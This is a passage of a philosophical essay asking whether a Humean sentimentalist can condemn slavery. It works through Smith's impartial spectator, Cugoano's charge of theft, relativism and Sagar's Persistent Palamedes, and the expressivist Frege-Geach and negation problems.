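In a preprint of his article *Gew gaws, baubles, frivolous objects, and trinkets*, Garrett describes how Hutcheson and his Glasgow predecessor Gershom Carmichael greatly narrowed the grounds on which earlier writers had defended slavery. Both held that the children of slaves are born free, and that victors who claimed a right to enslave the defeated were trying to excuse injustice to civilians.

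Smith, who attended Hutcheson's lectures, relied on what he called the impartial spectator, the standpoint we learn to take when we judge without favouring anyone. When we see an injury from this standpoint, we sympathise with the victim and share her resentment. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* imagines a world in which nobody resented anything on another person's behalf. It is hard to see why anyone there would care whether others received justice.

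Garrett reads Smith as holding that a natural right is one whose violation the impartial spectator would recognise as an injury in any circumstances. Scholars disagree about how seriously Smith meant his talk of natural rights. Garrett thinks Smith regarded slavery as a complete violation of them, because a master controls the slave's life, body, marriage and labour, and everything the slave makes.

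Hume asked whether we would feel the effects of the slave's resentment, while Smith asked whether an impartial spectator would share it. A woman chained in the hold of a ship cannot make her captors feel the effects of her resentment, but the spectator still resents her treatment.

So the gap is specific to Hume's theory, and other sentimentalists can avoid it. It may even come from his disagreement with one of them, since *Hume's Peculiar Definition of Justice* traces his narrow definition to his argument against Hutcheson's moral sense. A Humean could close the gap by giving up the claim that all rights come from conventions, while still holding that moral judgment rests on feeling. Hume's own theory already contains much of what she would need. *Sympathizing with Injustice* (2020) argues that resentment felt through sympathy is already central to his theory of justice, and his common point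 of view could largely fill the role of Smith's spectator.

Hume brought in conventions because it is not obvious why anyone should feel a breach of property rules as a personal injury. Vaccari (2026) is still trying to explain this in *Resentment, injury, and the moralization of justice in Hume*. But people don't need a convention to resent being whipped.

### Why slavery lasted

If slavery so clearly violates rights that a spectator would recognise, why did it last so long, and why did so few spectators object? Smith found this even more puzzling because he thought free labour was cheaper in the end. Garrett finds six causes in Smith's answer. The most basic is a love of domineering, which Garrett defines as a desire to have other people below us and unable to resist. A master with this desire wants to turn other people into the weak creatures of Hume's example, and if Hume's principle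 were right, a master who fully succeeded could not be charged with injustice.

Custom then makes the practice seem normal. Sympathy fails because the masters are so much richer than the people they own, and so afraid of them. Much of a planter's wealth consisted of slaves, so freeing them made him poorer even if the country gained. Planters in colonial assemblies could use their political power to protect that wealth. Smith remarked that the Quakers of Pennsylvania could not have owned many slaves, or they would never have agreed to free them. Slavery in the New World also began outside the law, when Columbus and Cortés disobeyed the Spanish crown, and it became an established institution before anyone could regulate it.

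Smith concluded that slavery had "hardly any possibility of being abolished". He was too pessimistic, since Parliament legislated against colonial slavery about seventy years later. But his account explains how someone could grow up among enslaved people and never take up the impartial standpoint towards them.

### What Cugoano added

Kidnappers seized Ottobah Cugoano on the Gold Coast, in present-day Ghana, when he was ten. Slave traders shipped him to Grenada, where Alexander Campbell eventually bought him. He became free on a trip to London. Garrett calls Cugoano's *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery* (1787) the most incisive British criticism of the slave trade in the eighteenth century.

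Cugoano described slavery as theft, in which traders and owners stole people along with their freedom, property and children. Garrett argues that Smith missed this. Smith thought slavery was a terrible violation of rights, but when he turned to economics he treated it as an inefficient way of employing people and compared its cost with that of wages. He kept the two subjects apart because he distrusted easy arguments that whatever is wrong must also be unprofitable, but few people would judge a theft by comparing its cost with that of buying the goods.

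If slavery is theft, anyone who profits from it is handling stolen goods. Smith told his students that "there is no such thing as slavery among us", although many Scots made their living from the colonies as managers, doctors and accountants. Cugoano held responsible every Briton who knew about the slave trade and did not campaign to end it. He was somewhat more lenient towards the African middlemen who supplied it. He called them villains, but thought Europeans had lured them with trinkets and fine clothes, and that they didn't know what awaited the people they sold.

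Cugoano did not object to every kind of bound labour. Olsthoorn (2025) shows in *After Abolition* that he wanted freed people to go on working for their former owners until they had served seven years in all, "without torture or oppression", nominally to repay the cost of their education. Olsthoorn concludes that Cugoano did not count unfreedom or exploitation as such among the injustices of slavery, each of which he linked to a particular kind of violence. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the charge of theft, since we don't usually expect people to work for whoever robbed them.

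The charge of theft is also awkward for Hume, because a thief takes what belongs to someone else, and on Hume's account nothing belongs to anyone without a convention. But the people whom the slave traders took already lived under some conventions. Garrett describes pawnship, a carefully regulated practice in which West African traders handed over relatives or dependants as security for credit. As the slave trade grew, creditors began to take hostages, and it became hard to tell pawnship from kidnapping.

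People who give each other credit are dealing for mutual advantage, so by Hume's account the boundaries of justice should include them all. Hume also held that whatever a man produces by his industry "ought, for ever, to be secured to him". A Humean can therefore agree with Cugoano that the traders and planters were thieves.

This argument is weaker for a child born on a plantation, who never belonged to a society that gave her any rights. To say that the planter wrongs her too, a Humean has to agree with Hutcheson that she was born free and base her right to freedom on what an impartial spectator would feel on her behalf.

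## What can a Humean say to a society that approves of slavery?

Whole societies have watched children grow up in slavery without feeling sympathy for them. In Rome, a master's family and friends and the magistrates all agreed that he could own people. If moral judgment rests on what spectators feel, a whole society's approval seems to count against a Humean who condemns slavery.

Hume's *A Dialogue*, published with the second *Enquiry* in 1751, imagines two friends arguing about moral differences between nations. One of them, Palamedes, describes visiting a country called Fourli, whose people he found highly civilised. Its most admired citizen, Alcheic, is married to his sister and courts a male student. He killed his child when he was short of money. His most celebrated deed was to join twenty or thirty others in stabbing a friend who had once saved his life. In the end he hangs himself,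 to general applause. The other friend, who narrates, refuses to believe that such a people could exist. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the Athenians, with a Roman or two mixed in, and that the murdered friend is Julius Caesar.

The narrator retaliates with a disguised description of the French, as a nation where gentlemen boast of seducing their friends' wives, kill their companions over a joke, and shut up several of their children in "jails" so that another can inherit everything. Pomona College's course notes, *Hume on Relativism* (2023), explain that the jails are monasteries and convents.

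This only helps Palamedes, who wanted to show that "fashion, vogue, custom, and law" are the chief foundation of all moral judgments. He asks how anyone can fix a standard if two civilised nations would each regard the other's best men with horror.

### The Rhine and the Rhone

The narrator answers that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes differently, though both rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity. In the same way, he thinks, every nation praises qualities because they are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others, and circumstances lead nations to different conclusions. An Athenian father who left his baby to die would have said that he did it out of love, thinking the poverty it would inherit worse than death. The men who killed tyrants saw no other way to recover public liberty. Anyone who proved to them that assassination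 does more harm than good would have "reformed their sentiments".

The narrator needs only the claim that all nations start from the same moral principles, so that experience and better reasoning can correct their mistakes. He doesn't claim that they reason equally well. A Humean can therefore criticise a foreign practice by arguing that it fails to do what its defenders value it for, rather than simply measuring it against the customs of her own country.

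She has to apply this to slavery herself, because neither friend mentions slavery among the things that make Athens shocking. Slaves appear only in passing. To show how secluded Greek women were, the narrator describes a lawsuit in which Demosthenes had to prove where a woman had been living. Apart from one doctor's evidence, he could do so only by calling for her female slaves to be tortured. The narrator remarks, "So reserved were Greek manners". A year later Hume published his attack on ancient slavery, where he gave this use of torture as one example of cruelty.

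### What kind of mistake was Roman slavery?

Some ancient approval of slavery rested on false beliefs, such as Aristotle's belief that some people are slaves by nature. A Roman might have thought that Italy would empty without slaves. Hume's evidence that slavery depopulated the provinces would have given him a reason to change his mind.

But Roman masters can hardly have been unaware of the suffering. Smith described in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* how an observer might misjudge it. He thought that people who grow up in harsh conditions learn to hide their pain, so their faces stay calm while their passions are at the "highest pitch of fury". A master who judged only by faces could mistake self-command for contentment. This doesn't excuse a master who has people whipped, since he expects whipping to work because it hurts.

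Even if the Romans knew the same facts as their modern critics, the two need not differ only in their feelings, because a person can know a fact and still ignore it when he judges. The Romans praised humanity, and when the emperor Claudius freed sick slaves whose owners had abandoned them, he evidently thought that slaves had some claim to it. The ancients also knew that anyone might become a slave. In *A Dialogue*, Hume's narrator tells an imaginary Athenian audience that their slaves are people "whom fortune has thrown down", and whom fortune may yet raise above them. A Greek who was captured in war and sold would have known what was wrong with his treatment. If he had approved of treating his own slaves the same way a year earlier, he had judged only from a master's point of view.

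A Humean can say that a society that approves of slavery is mistaken, because people who use moral words commit themselves to a point of view that they can share with everyone listening. The narrator of Hume's "A Dialogue" argues that different moral customs come from the same principles, as two rivers can come from the same mountain, but this doesn't show that the society is mistaken. His principle that we praise what is useful or agreeable to oneself "or to others" doesn't specify who the others are. Slavery was useful to many Athenians, and if only citizens count, his principle implies that they were right to approve of it. The Humean also needs the common point of view, which covers everyone a master's conduct affects, including the slaves.

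The narrator also protests against trying "a Greek or Roman by the common law of England", and asks us to hear the man defend himself by his own maxims before we judge him. This is a fair way to decide how much to blame a Roman master, but a poor way to decide whether slavery was wrong unless we also hear the slave. The Pomona notes describe the narrator as hard to classify, because his reluctance to condemn makes him something of a relativist in practice, yet he thinks that all peoples fundamentally value the same things.

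### Persistent Palamedes

In *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, Sagar (2025) agrees with most commentators that the narrator defeats Palamedes. But he thinks Hume chose too easy an opponent, so he invents a harder one called Persistent Palamedes.

This man lives beside the Rhine, where people use the river water to wash and feed their babies. He learns that people on the Rhone use their river to drown babies. He takes no comfort in the fact that both rivers rise in the same mountains. He thinks drowning babies must be wrong "come what may", even if the people on the Rhone find it useful or agreeable, and he cannot see how Hume's principles allow anyone to say so.

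Then he begins to doubt his own belief. If he had been born beside the Rhone, he would have thought it permissible, and perhaps a duty, to drown babies. Only chance placed him on the Rhine, so his belief is contingent on where he was born. He reasons that a contingent belief is arbitrary, and that an arbitrary belief has none of the authority we expect of morality. Sagar's example is infanticide, but the argument applies equally to slavery. A woman in Edinburgh who hates slavery would probably have accepted it if she had been a planter's daughter in Jamaica in 1750.

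The step from "contingent" to "arbitrary" is the weakest in this argument. The planter's daughter would also have blamed malaria on bad air. The woman in Edinburgh knows that mosquitoes carry it only because of when she was born, but she has no reason to give up the belief, because she can point to evidence that the planter's daughter didn't have. The difficulty also isn't unique to Hume. Aristotle was a realist, and he too probably believed in natural slavery partly because of where he lived.

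So the accident of birth should worry us only if we have no other support for our belief. Against most slaveholders, a Humean does have some. She can take full account of what the masters gain and still condemn slavery, whereas their approval usually depends on leaving the slaves out of account. She would still disapprove if she learned everything a planter knows, but he might stop approving if he spent a year working in his own fields.

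This reply doesn't help with a society that has its facts right, considers everyone, and approves anyway. Hume seems to have doubted that such a society could exist. In the second *Enquiry*, he wrote that the final moral verdict probably depends on a feeling "which nature has made universal in the whole species". But this claim about human nature might be false, and Persistent Palamedes wants infanticide to be wrong even if it is.

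### Where taste and morals part

Sagar contrasts the dialogue with *Of the Standard of Taste*, an essay on art that Hume wrote a few years later. In it, Hume asked how anyone can be wrong about beauty if beauty exists only in the mind. He answered that some people are better judges than others, and illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other that it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

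Good judges notice such things, have good sense and long practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Hume thought we could argue about whether a particular person has these qualities, since these are "questions of fact, not of sentiment".

A Humean can use this account to argue that the planter is a bad judge of slavery. His income depends on the verdict, and he has grown up with the practice and can compare it with little else. He may have stopped noticing things that a visitor would see at once. Testimony can also confirm a suspicion, as the key did. When Cugoano published his book in 1787, readers who had suspected what slavery was like could learn it from a man whom traders had kidnapped as a child.

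Hume allowed, however, that good judges sometimes differ and neither is at fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard settles which preference is right. Sagar points out that we can accept such disagreement about Mozart and Beethoven, because little depends on it, but not about infanticide. If someone sincerely approved of drowning babies, we could not simply agree to disagree. He concludes that Hume's way of constructing a standard of taste does not transfer easily to morals.

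Sagar does not mention that Hume made a similar distinction near the end of the same essay. Hume thought we should overlook innocent differences in manners, as when princesses in old poems fetch water from the spring or ancestors wear ruffs in their portraits. But he thought a poem was worse if it described vicious conduct without any sign of blame. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments", he wrote, and he found a lack of humanity even in Homer. He evidently did not think that disagreements between nations about cruelty were like disagreements between readers about Ovid.

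This reply only partly meets Sagar's challenge. Hume explained that we find it hard to change our moral feelings because "long custom" has made them familiar, and he thought that a man who is confident in his moral standard is "justly jealous of it". A confident slaveholder could defend himself in the same words. Persistent Palamedes would add that his worry was about custom.

### Smith on custom and infanticide

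Part V of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* is about the influence of custom, and Sagar reads it as a response to Hume's dialogue. Smith thought that we learn to judge ourselves only by growing up among other people, so he too had to explain why morality isn't simply whatever those people think. One critic, the philosopher James Mackintosh, complained that Smith's theory "renders all morality relative".

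Smith thought that custom could reconcile us to almost any style of dress or building, but never to the conduct of Nero. He believed moral feelings were stronger than feelings about beauty, so custom could leave them "somewhat warpt" but not "entirely perverted". He considered most differences between nations small, such as the Poles putting hospitality ahead of good housekeeping, or the Dutch putting thrift ahead of generosity.

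Smith admitted that custom can have much worse effects on particular practices, such as the killing of newborn babies in Greece. He supposed it began among people so poor that a parent often could not feed both himself and his child, which made it more pardonable. Habit then preserved the practice in prosperous Athens, where parents abandoned babies for mere convenience. Even Plato and Aristotle supported it with "far-fetched considerations of public utility". Smith thought such cases must remain exceptions, because no society could survive if people generally behaved like this.

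Sagar argues that this fails as a reply to relativism. Smith needed most moral differences to be unimportant, and many are not. Sagar mentions female genital mutilation and the persecution of gay people, and adds that Smith's readers knew about polygamy in the Old Testament and the Athenians' sexual relationships with boys. Infanticide was not an isolated custom either, since it was bound up with what Athenians believed about family, death and civic duty. If infanticide is permissible for people in desperate conditions, then our horror at it also seems to depend on being born in comfort. Sagar finds it puzzling that Smith left this part almost unchanged through six editions and 31 years.

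The last of these criticisms seems less damaging than the others. Someone who kills a baby because both of them would otherwise starve has a different reason from someone who kills a baby because it is inconvenient, and a single standard can treat the two cases differently. The planter has no such excuse. Smith thought that people must be fairly comfortable before they can feel much for others, but sugar planters were very comfortable.

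Slavery is a harder case for Smith than infanticide. On Hume's account, it shaped Roman households, farms, law courts and manners, so it was hardly a single bad practice in an otherwise decent society, yet Rome lasted for centuries. Smith observes elsewhere in the book that even robbers and murderers must refrain from robbing and murdering one another to live together. But they can still rob everyone else. Similarly, a slave society can survive if the masters treat each other justly, so the need for social stability does little to protect the people they own.

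Smith's example still shows that someone with his theory can condemn what his country allows. In the same chapter he praised the courage of the Africans whom British traders were selling. He called them "nations of heroes" and thought their subjection to men from Europe's jails was the cruellest turn of fortune in history. He also had a good answer to people who defended a practice because everyone did it. They seemed, he said, to think this a sufficient apology for conduct that was in itself "most unjust and unreasonable".

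### Why not be a relativist?

A relativist would tell Persistent Palamedes that he is asking for something nobody can have. *Styles of Moral Relativism* traces the view to the idea that morality comes at least partly from a shared way of life, and that ways of life vary. Its history begins with Herodotus, who described how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies. Darius then asked some Indians, who ate their dead, what he would have to pay them to burn theirs. Both groups were horrified, and Herodotus concluded that custom is king. Sturgeon (2009), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, describes relativism as a common response to the suspicion that such disagreements cannot be settled.

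Hume's narrator could answer Herodotus's example easily, since the Greeks and the Indians were both honouring their fathers. The philosopher Jesse Prinz is harder to answer, because he starts from Hume's own idea that moral judgment rests on feeling. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he argues that to think something wrong is to be disposed to feel emotions such as anger or guilt about it. Upbringing and culture largely determine which of these dispositions a person has. Prinz concludes that a moral claim is true or false only relative to someone's moral feelings, and that no further fact makes one set of feelings the right one.

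On this view an abolitionist speaks truly when she says that slavery is wrong, and a Roman master may also speak truly when he denies it. Prinz does not think that we must tolerate the master. Our own values may require us to stop him. We can also criticise a morality for being inconsistent or for resting on false beliefs. But if the master's values are consistent and his factual beliefs are true, a relativist cannot say that he is mistaken.

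A Humean can ask whose feelings count as a society's. Enslaved people made up around nine-tenths of Jamaica's population in 1750, so anyone who says that Jamaica approved of slavery is counting only the feelings of the planters and their friends. The relativist may answer that moral claims are relative to individuals, not to societies. Then a planter who calls slavery right and a woman who calls it wrong after he has sold her child both speak truly, and it is unclear whether they even contradict each other. Hume introduced the common point of view to avoid this kind of result.

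A Humean can also accept everything Prinz says about the influence of culture without accepting his conclusion. Hume knew that custom biases our feelings, and we can correct for that bias from the common point of view, as we do for distance. People's uncorrected feelings vary, but that doesn't show that each of those feelings is correct. A Humean does have to assume that people who made the corrections would mostly agree about slavery. This seems reasonable when so much of the approval came from people who profited from slavery.

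A Humean may still face a society that makes all the corrections Hume calls for and approves of slavery anyway. A relativist will say that neither side is at fault, but saying that a slaveholding society is not at fault is itself a moral judgment, and a Humean who disapproves of slavery has no reason to make it. She can go on condemning the society while admitting that she cannot prove her case from that society's own principles.

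This is probably the best answer to Persistent Palamedes, but not every Humean can give it. Some Humeans think "slavery is wrong" describes what all properly placed spectators would feel, and they have to give up that judgment if some of those spectators would not feel it. The answer suits an expressivist better, because she does not think the spectators' agreement makes her judgment true. Sagar recommends Simon Blackburn, along with Bernard Williams, to sentimentalists who want to do better than Hume and Smith.

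### The planter who knows everything

A Humean may also have to deal with a single planter who knows all the facts, understands how others judge him, and doesn't care. The "sensible knave" Hume discussed near the end of the second *Enquiry* is rather like this. He agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, but breaks the rules when he can profit without doing noticeable harm to society. Hume admitted that it would be difficult to convince a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. An honest person doesn't need one, because he hates the thought of treachery. Hume added that knaves often grow careless and get caught, and that even those who succeed give up a good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

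These warnings would worry the planter less than they worry the knave. The knave has to hide what he does, but the law protects the planter, and his neighbours respect him for owning slaves. He doesn't expect to be caught, and he already has a good opinion of himself.

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) discussed Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from what every rational agent must value. He imagined a more extreme figure, a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer and who pursues it with perfect consistency. Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on his own values, accepts that such a Caligula would have most reason to torture people. If she is right, Caligula has no compelling reason to do what morality requires, but the torture may still be morally wrong.

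Some philosophers reply that such a person is impossible. To understand someone's pain fully, they argue, I must imagine it as it feels, and nobody can do that without being against it. Hume's account of sympathy is partly similar, since he thought that a vivid enough idea of a feeling becomes the feeling. But a planter can have his facts right without imagining every whipping so vividly. Even if he did imagine them that way, his dislike of the pain might be weaker than his desire for the money.

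The planter's indifference doesn't prevent a Humean from judging that he acts wrongly. She judges him by how his conduct affects the people he deals with, and their suffering doesn't depend on what he feels about it. Bernard Williams thought that a man has a reason to do something only if it connects with what he already cares about, but he also thought that we could call a man who mistreats his wife selfish and brutal even if nothing he cared about gave him a reason to stop.

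The Humean may be unable to give the planter a reason he is bound to accept. Hume thought reason alone could not move a man who is consistent, has no false beliefs and feels nothing for his victims. But real slaveholders were usually easier to argue with than Caligula, because their defenders relied on false claims about slaves that a critic could refute. A slaveholder who didn't care about his slaves would have needed such claims only to persuade others.

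A realist can say that the planter has a reason to free his slaves whether or not he cares about them. If realism is true, this is a real difference from Hume's view, since the planter is then wrong about what he has reason to do. But he can answer that he sees no such reason, and the realist has nothing further to show him. Korsgaard argues, more ambitiously, that anyone who acts for reasons must value his own humanity, and so must value everyone else's. If this argument worked, the planter would be contradicting himself, which is a stronger charge than Hume could make. Gibbard uses the example of Caligula to argue that it fails, because someone can consistently value only his own ends.

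A government can stop a planter from keeping slaves without convincing him that slavery is wrong. Parliament legislated against colonial slavery in 1833 without waiting for the slave owners to agree. It did give them a reason they were willing to accept, £20 million in compensation, but it paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

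## If a moral judgment expresses an attitude, can it be denied, argued for or reasoned from?

A Humean who condemns a slaveholding society wants to contradict the people who defend it. Reid, a critic of Hume, argued in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that if moral approval were only a feeling, people who praised or blamed someone would merely be talking about themselves.

### Reporting a feeling and expressing one

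Reid imagined a friend saying that a man "did well and worthily", and then that the man's conduct "gave me a very agreeable feeling". If approval is nothing but a feeling, the two remarks should mean the same thing. But the first gives the friend's opinion of the man, while the second only tells us about the friend. We can reject his opinion without offending him, but if we deny that he had the feeling, we accuse him of lying. When the planter replies that slavery is not wrong, he isn't accusing his critic of lying about his feelings.

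Reid also thought that the feeling depends on a judgment. In his example, we admire a man who exerts himself in a good cause, but our admiration vanishes if we learn that he was bribed. Hume could have accepted this example, since he held that we should withdraw a moral sentiment that rests on a false belief, in this case about the man's motives. But Reid needed the further claim that we judge the man to deserve esteem before we feel any, which the example doesn't show.

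G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, made the simpler objection in *Ethics* (1912) that if the planter and his critic each report only their own feelings, both can be telling the truth, so they don't disagree. In a passage reprinted as *The Reading Selection from Ethics*, Moore added that one person's feelings towards the same action may change completely. A slave captain might approve of his voyages at thirty and detest them at sixty. If his judgments only reported his feelings, both were true, and he cannot say at sixty that the earlier one was false.

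This is a serious objection to subjectivism about the speaker's own feelings. Charles Stevenson, an American emotivist, showed how someone who thinks that moral judgments express feelings can avoid it. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If I think a ship has sailed and you think it hasn't, we disagree in belief, and one of us is mistaken. If I want us to spend our one free evening at the theatre and you want us to stay at home, we disagree in attitude, because we can't both have what we want, but neither of us need be mistaken. An abolitionist who expresses hostility to slavery and a planter who expresses support for it also disagree in attitude. Stevenson thought that moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement, so the two can also argue about the facts, such as how many enslaved people die on the voyage.

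In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson also rejected definitions of what is good in terms of what other people favour, because someone may see that most people approve of a thing without being any more inclined to favour it himself. A perfect survey of opinion in Jamaica would therefore not have settled whether slavery was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore at first conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but soon took this back, saying he could not imagine what had induced him to consider it.

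### "If slavery is wrong"

Disagreement in attitude explains how two people can clash when each of them makes a moral judgment outright. But people also use moral sentences as parts of longer ones, as in this argument:

1. If slavery is wrong, then helping slave traders is wrong.
2. Slavery is wrong.
3. So helping slave traders is wrong.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 is committed to line 3. According to expressivists, someone who asserts line 2 expresses disapproval of slavery. The same words express no disapproval in line 1. A Bristol merchant who insures slave ships could accept line 1 and add that, since slavery is not wrong, he has nothing to be ashamed of. If the meaning of "slavery is wrong" is simply the disapproval it expresses, the words change meaning between lines 1 and 2, and the argument fails. Similarly, "If Tom is at the bank, his boots are muddy" and "Tom is at the bank"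 don't imply that his boots are muddy if the first "bank" is a riverbank and the second is where he cashes a cheque.

The British philosopher Peter Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s. He drew on the logician Gottlob Frege's point that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it, so philosophers call it the Frege-Geach problem. The problem doesn't affect a realist, who thinks that "slavery is wrong" attributes the same property to slavery in both lines. A simple subjectivist also avoids the change of meaning, but line 1 then becomes "if I disapprove of slavery, then I disapprove of helping slave traders". This is a claim about the speaker's psychology, and it may be false of a woman who accepts line 1 but has never had feelings about insurers.

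Commands offer expressivists some hope, because a command can appear in a longer sentence without the speaker giving it outright. *The Frege Geach Problem*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook*, gives the example "if there's beer, get me one". But a command, unlike a moral sentence, cannot come straight after "if", so "if free your slaves, then..." is not English.

According to Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, expressivists since R. M. Hare have replied that Geach's conclusion does not follow. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same thing in both, and we understand the longer sentence from the meanings of its parts. An expressivist can likewise say that a complex moral sentence expresses an attitude that depends on the attitudes its parts express when they stand alone.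 The expressivist still has to say which attitude that is, and why it is inconsistent to accept lines 1 and 2 and deny line 3.

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid this work with a minimal theory of truth, on which calling a claim true adds nothing to asserting it. "It is true that slavery is wrong" then amounts to "slavery is wrong". This lets an expressivist call the planter's opinion false, which sounds much better than saying she dislikes it. It also seems to let her explain valid arguments in the usual way, as those whose conclusion must be true if the premises are.

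James Dreier invented a word to show why this isn't enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* describes. People call out "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later start to say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the right grammar to follow "if", and we can stipulate that it obeys the ordinary rules of inference. But we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

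Minimal truth can also make expressivism hard to distinguish from its rivals. If a belief is merely whatever state of mind we express with a sentence we can call true, then the judgment that slavery is wrong is a belief. Dreier suggests that realists and expressivists still differ, because realists explain our moral thought and talk by moral truths, while expressivists explain our talk of moral truth by how we use it. If so, expressivists cannot use truth to explain why the argument about slave traders is valid, and have to appeal to the attitudes themselves.

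### Attitudes towards combinations of attitudes

Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that a sentence like line 1 expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. Someone who asserts it disapproves of condemning slavery without also condemning those who help slave traders. If she also accepts line 2 but does not condemn the helpers, she has the combination of attitudes that she disapproves of. Blackburn called this "a fractured sensibility".

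This explains why we would criticise her, but perhaps not why the argument is valid. Many people disapprove of losing their temper even as they do it, and they fall short of their standards without contradicting themselves. Similarly, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to say, although it could be true. If this sort of clash were a contradiction, "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" would be contradictory too, but most philosophers think it is consistent, though self-defeating. Defenders reply that a sentence can convey an attitude without expressing it in the strict sense that matters for logic.

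Gibbard, who imagined the perfectly consistent Caligula, gave a more systematic answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He considered combinations of a complete set of facts with a complete set of norms, which classify every possible action as forbidden, permitted or required. On his account, when we make a judgment, we rule out some of these combinations. For example, if I judge that a certain voyage is wrong, I rule out the combination in which the ship carries only timber and the norms forbid nothing except trading in slaves.

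The argument about slave traders needs only four kinds of norms:

| The norms on slavery | The norms on helping slave traders | Does line 1 rule them out? | Does line 2 rule them out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Forbid | No | No |
| Forbid | Permit | Yes | No |
| Permit | Forbid | No | Yes |
| Permit | Permit | No | Yes |

Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has ruled out all norms except those that forbid both. If she then denies line 3, she rules those out too and has no possible norms left to accept. The method works for "and", "or" and "if", and for arguments that mix facts with morals. In a 2003 book, Gibbard used plans instead of norms but kept the structure.

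Gibbard's method doesn't show that moral judgments are attitudes. A realist could use the same table and say that we rule out a set of norms by believing it is incorrect. This is partly an advantage, since expressivists want moral reasoning to look just as it would if realism were true. But expressivists need ruling out to be something a person can do without having a moral belief, and they still have to explain what it is and why two such states of mind conflict.

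### Three places for "not"

Nicholas Unwin showed how hard it is for an expressivist to explain the simplest case, the conflict between "slavery is wrong" and "slavery is not wrong". Let *s* stand for keeping slaves, *W* for "is wrong", *T* for "she thinks that", *D* for "she disapproves of", and ¬ for "not".

| In words | As a thought | As disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks that keeping slaves is wrong | T(W(s)) | D(s) |
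| She does not think that keeping slaves is wrong | ¬T(W(s)) | ¬D(s) |
| She thinks that keeping slaves is not wrong | T(¬W(s)) | ? |
| She thinks that not keeping slaves is wrong | T(W(¬s)) | D(¬s) |

Someone who has never considered the matter does not think that keeping slaves is wrong. The planter goes further and thinks that it is not wrong. A fanatic might think that there is a duty to keep slaves, so that not keeping them is wrong. We can describe all three people by inserting "not" at different places in "She thinks that keeping slaves is wrong." "She disapproves of keeping slaves" has only two places for "not", and neither gives us the planter's opinion. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* makes the similar point that someone who expresses disapproval of not cheating has expressed nothing about cheating.

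Schroeder proves that the planter's opinion cannot consist in disapproval of something else. The proof is easier to follow with a harmless action such as drinking tea. Suppose that when we think drinking tea is not wrong, we are disapproving of something, *x*. For this disapproval to conflict with disapproval of drinking tea in the way that contradictory beliefs do, *x* must be incompatible with drinking tea. By the same reasoning, when we think not drinking tea is not wrong, we are disapproving of some *y* that is incompatible with not drinking it. Anyone who does *x* doesn't drink tea, and anyone who does *y* does drink it, so *x* and *y* are incompatible. The two opinions would therefore contradict each other. But most of us consistently think that there is nothing wrong with drinking tea and nothing wrong with abstaining.

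The usual solution is to add a new attitude and say that the planter tolerates slavery. It is odd to tolerate and disapprove of the same thing, but Schroeder objects that expressivists have not explained why it is inconsistent. When I believe both that a ship has sailed and that it hasn't, I have one attitude towards two things that cannot both be so. Intending to go conflicts with intending not to go in the same way. Tolerance and disapproval, however, are two attitudes towards one thing. Expressivists also need further attitudes for "slavery is wrong and piracy is wrong", for the denial of that sentence, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this infinite series, but say only that its members conflict with one another in the right ways.

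Schroeder finds the same gap in Gibbard's theory. Gibbard needed to explain why the state of mind that "slavery is not wrong" expresses conflicts with thinking that slavery is wrong, but he in effect defines it as whatever state conflicts with that thought. His 2003 version also relies on imaginary planners who have decided about every action and are never indifferent, so it doesn't distinguish the planter, who thinks that keeping slaves is not wrong, from the fanatic, who thinks that not keeping them is wrong. Dreier corrects this by allowing the planners to be indifferent, but Schroeder thinks that the conflict remains unexplained.

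### Schroeder's repair and its price

Schroeder thinks the problem is that disapproval has too little structure. To believe that grass is green is to have a general attitude, belief, towards the thought that grass is green. If "believing-green" were a single indivisible attitude towards grass, there would be no place for the "not" in "she believes that grass is not green". So he proposes dividing disapproval into a general positive attitude, which he calls being for, and what that attitude is directed at. He suggests that to think slavery wrong is to be for blaming people for it.

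If *F* stands for "she is for", *B* for "blaming for" and *s* for "keeping slaves", then "she thinks that keeping slaves is wrong" becomes F(B(s)). "Not" can now go in all three places: ¬F(B(s)), F(¬B(s)) and F(B(¬s)). The planter is for not blaming people for keeping slaves, and his critic is for blaming them. They have the same attitude towards incompatible things, as people with contradictory beliefs or intentions do.

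The argument about slave traders works in the same way. Someone who accepts line 2 is for blaming people for slavery. Someone who accepts line 1 is for either not blaming people for slavery or blaming them for helping the traders. Together, these attitudes commit her to being for blaming people for helping the traders. If she also denies line 3, she is for not blaming them, and no course of action would satisfy all her attitudes. Schroeder only has to assume that being for contradictory things is inconsistent, as intending them is. Even this assumption is open to question, since some philosophers think that intentions conflict only because they involve beliefs.

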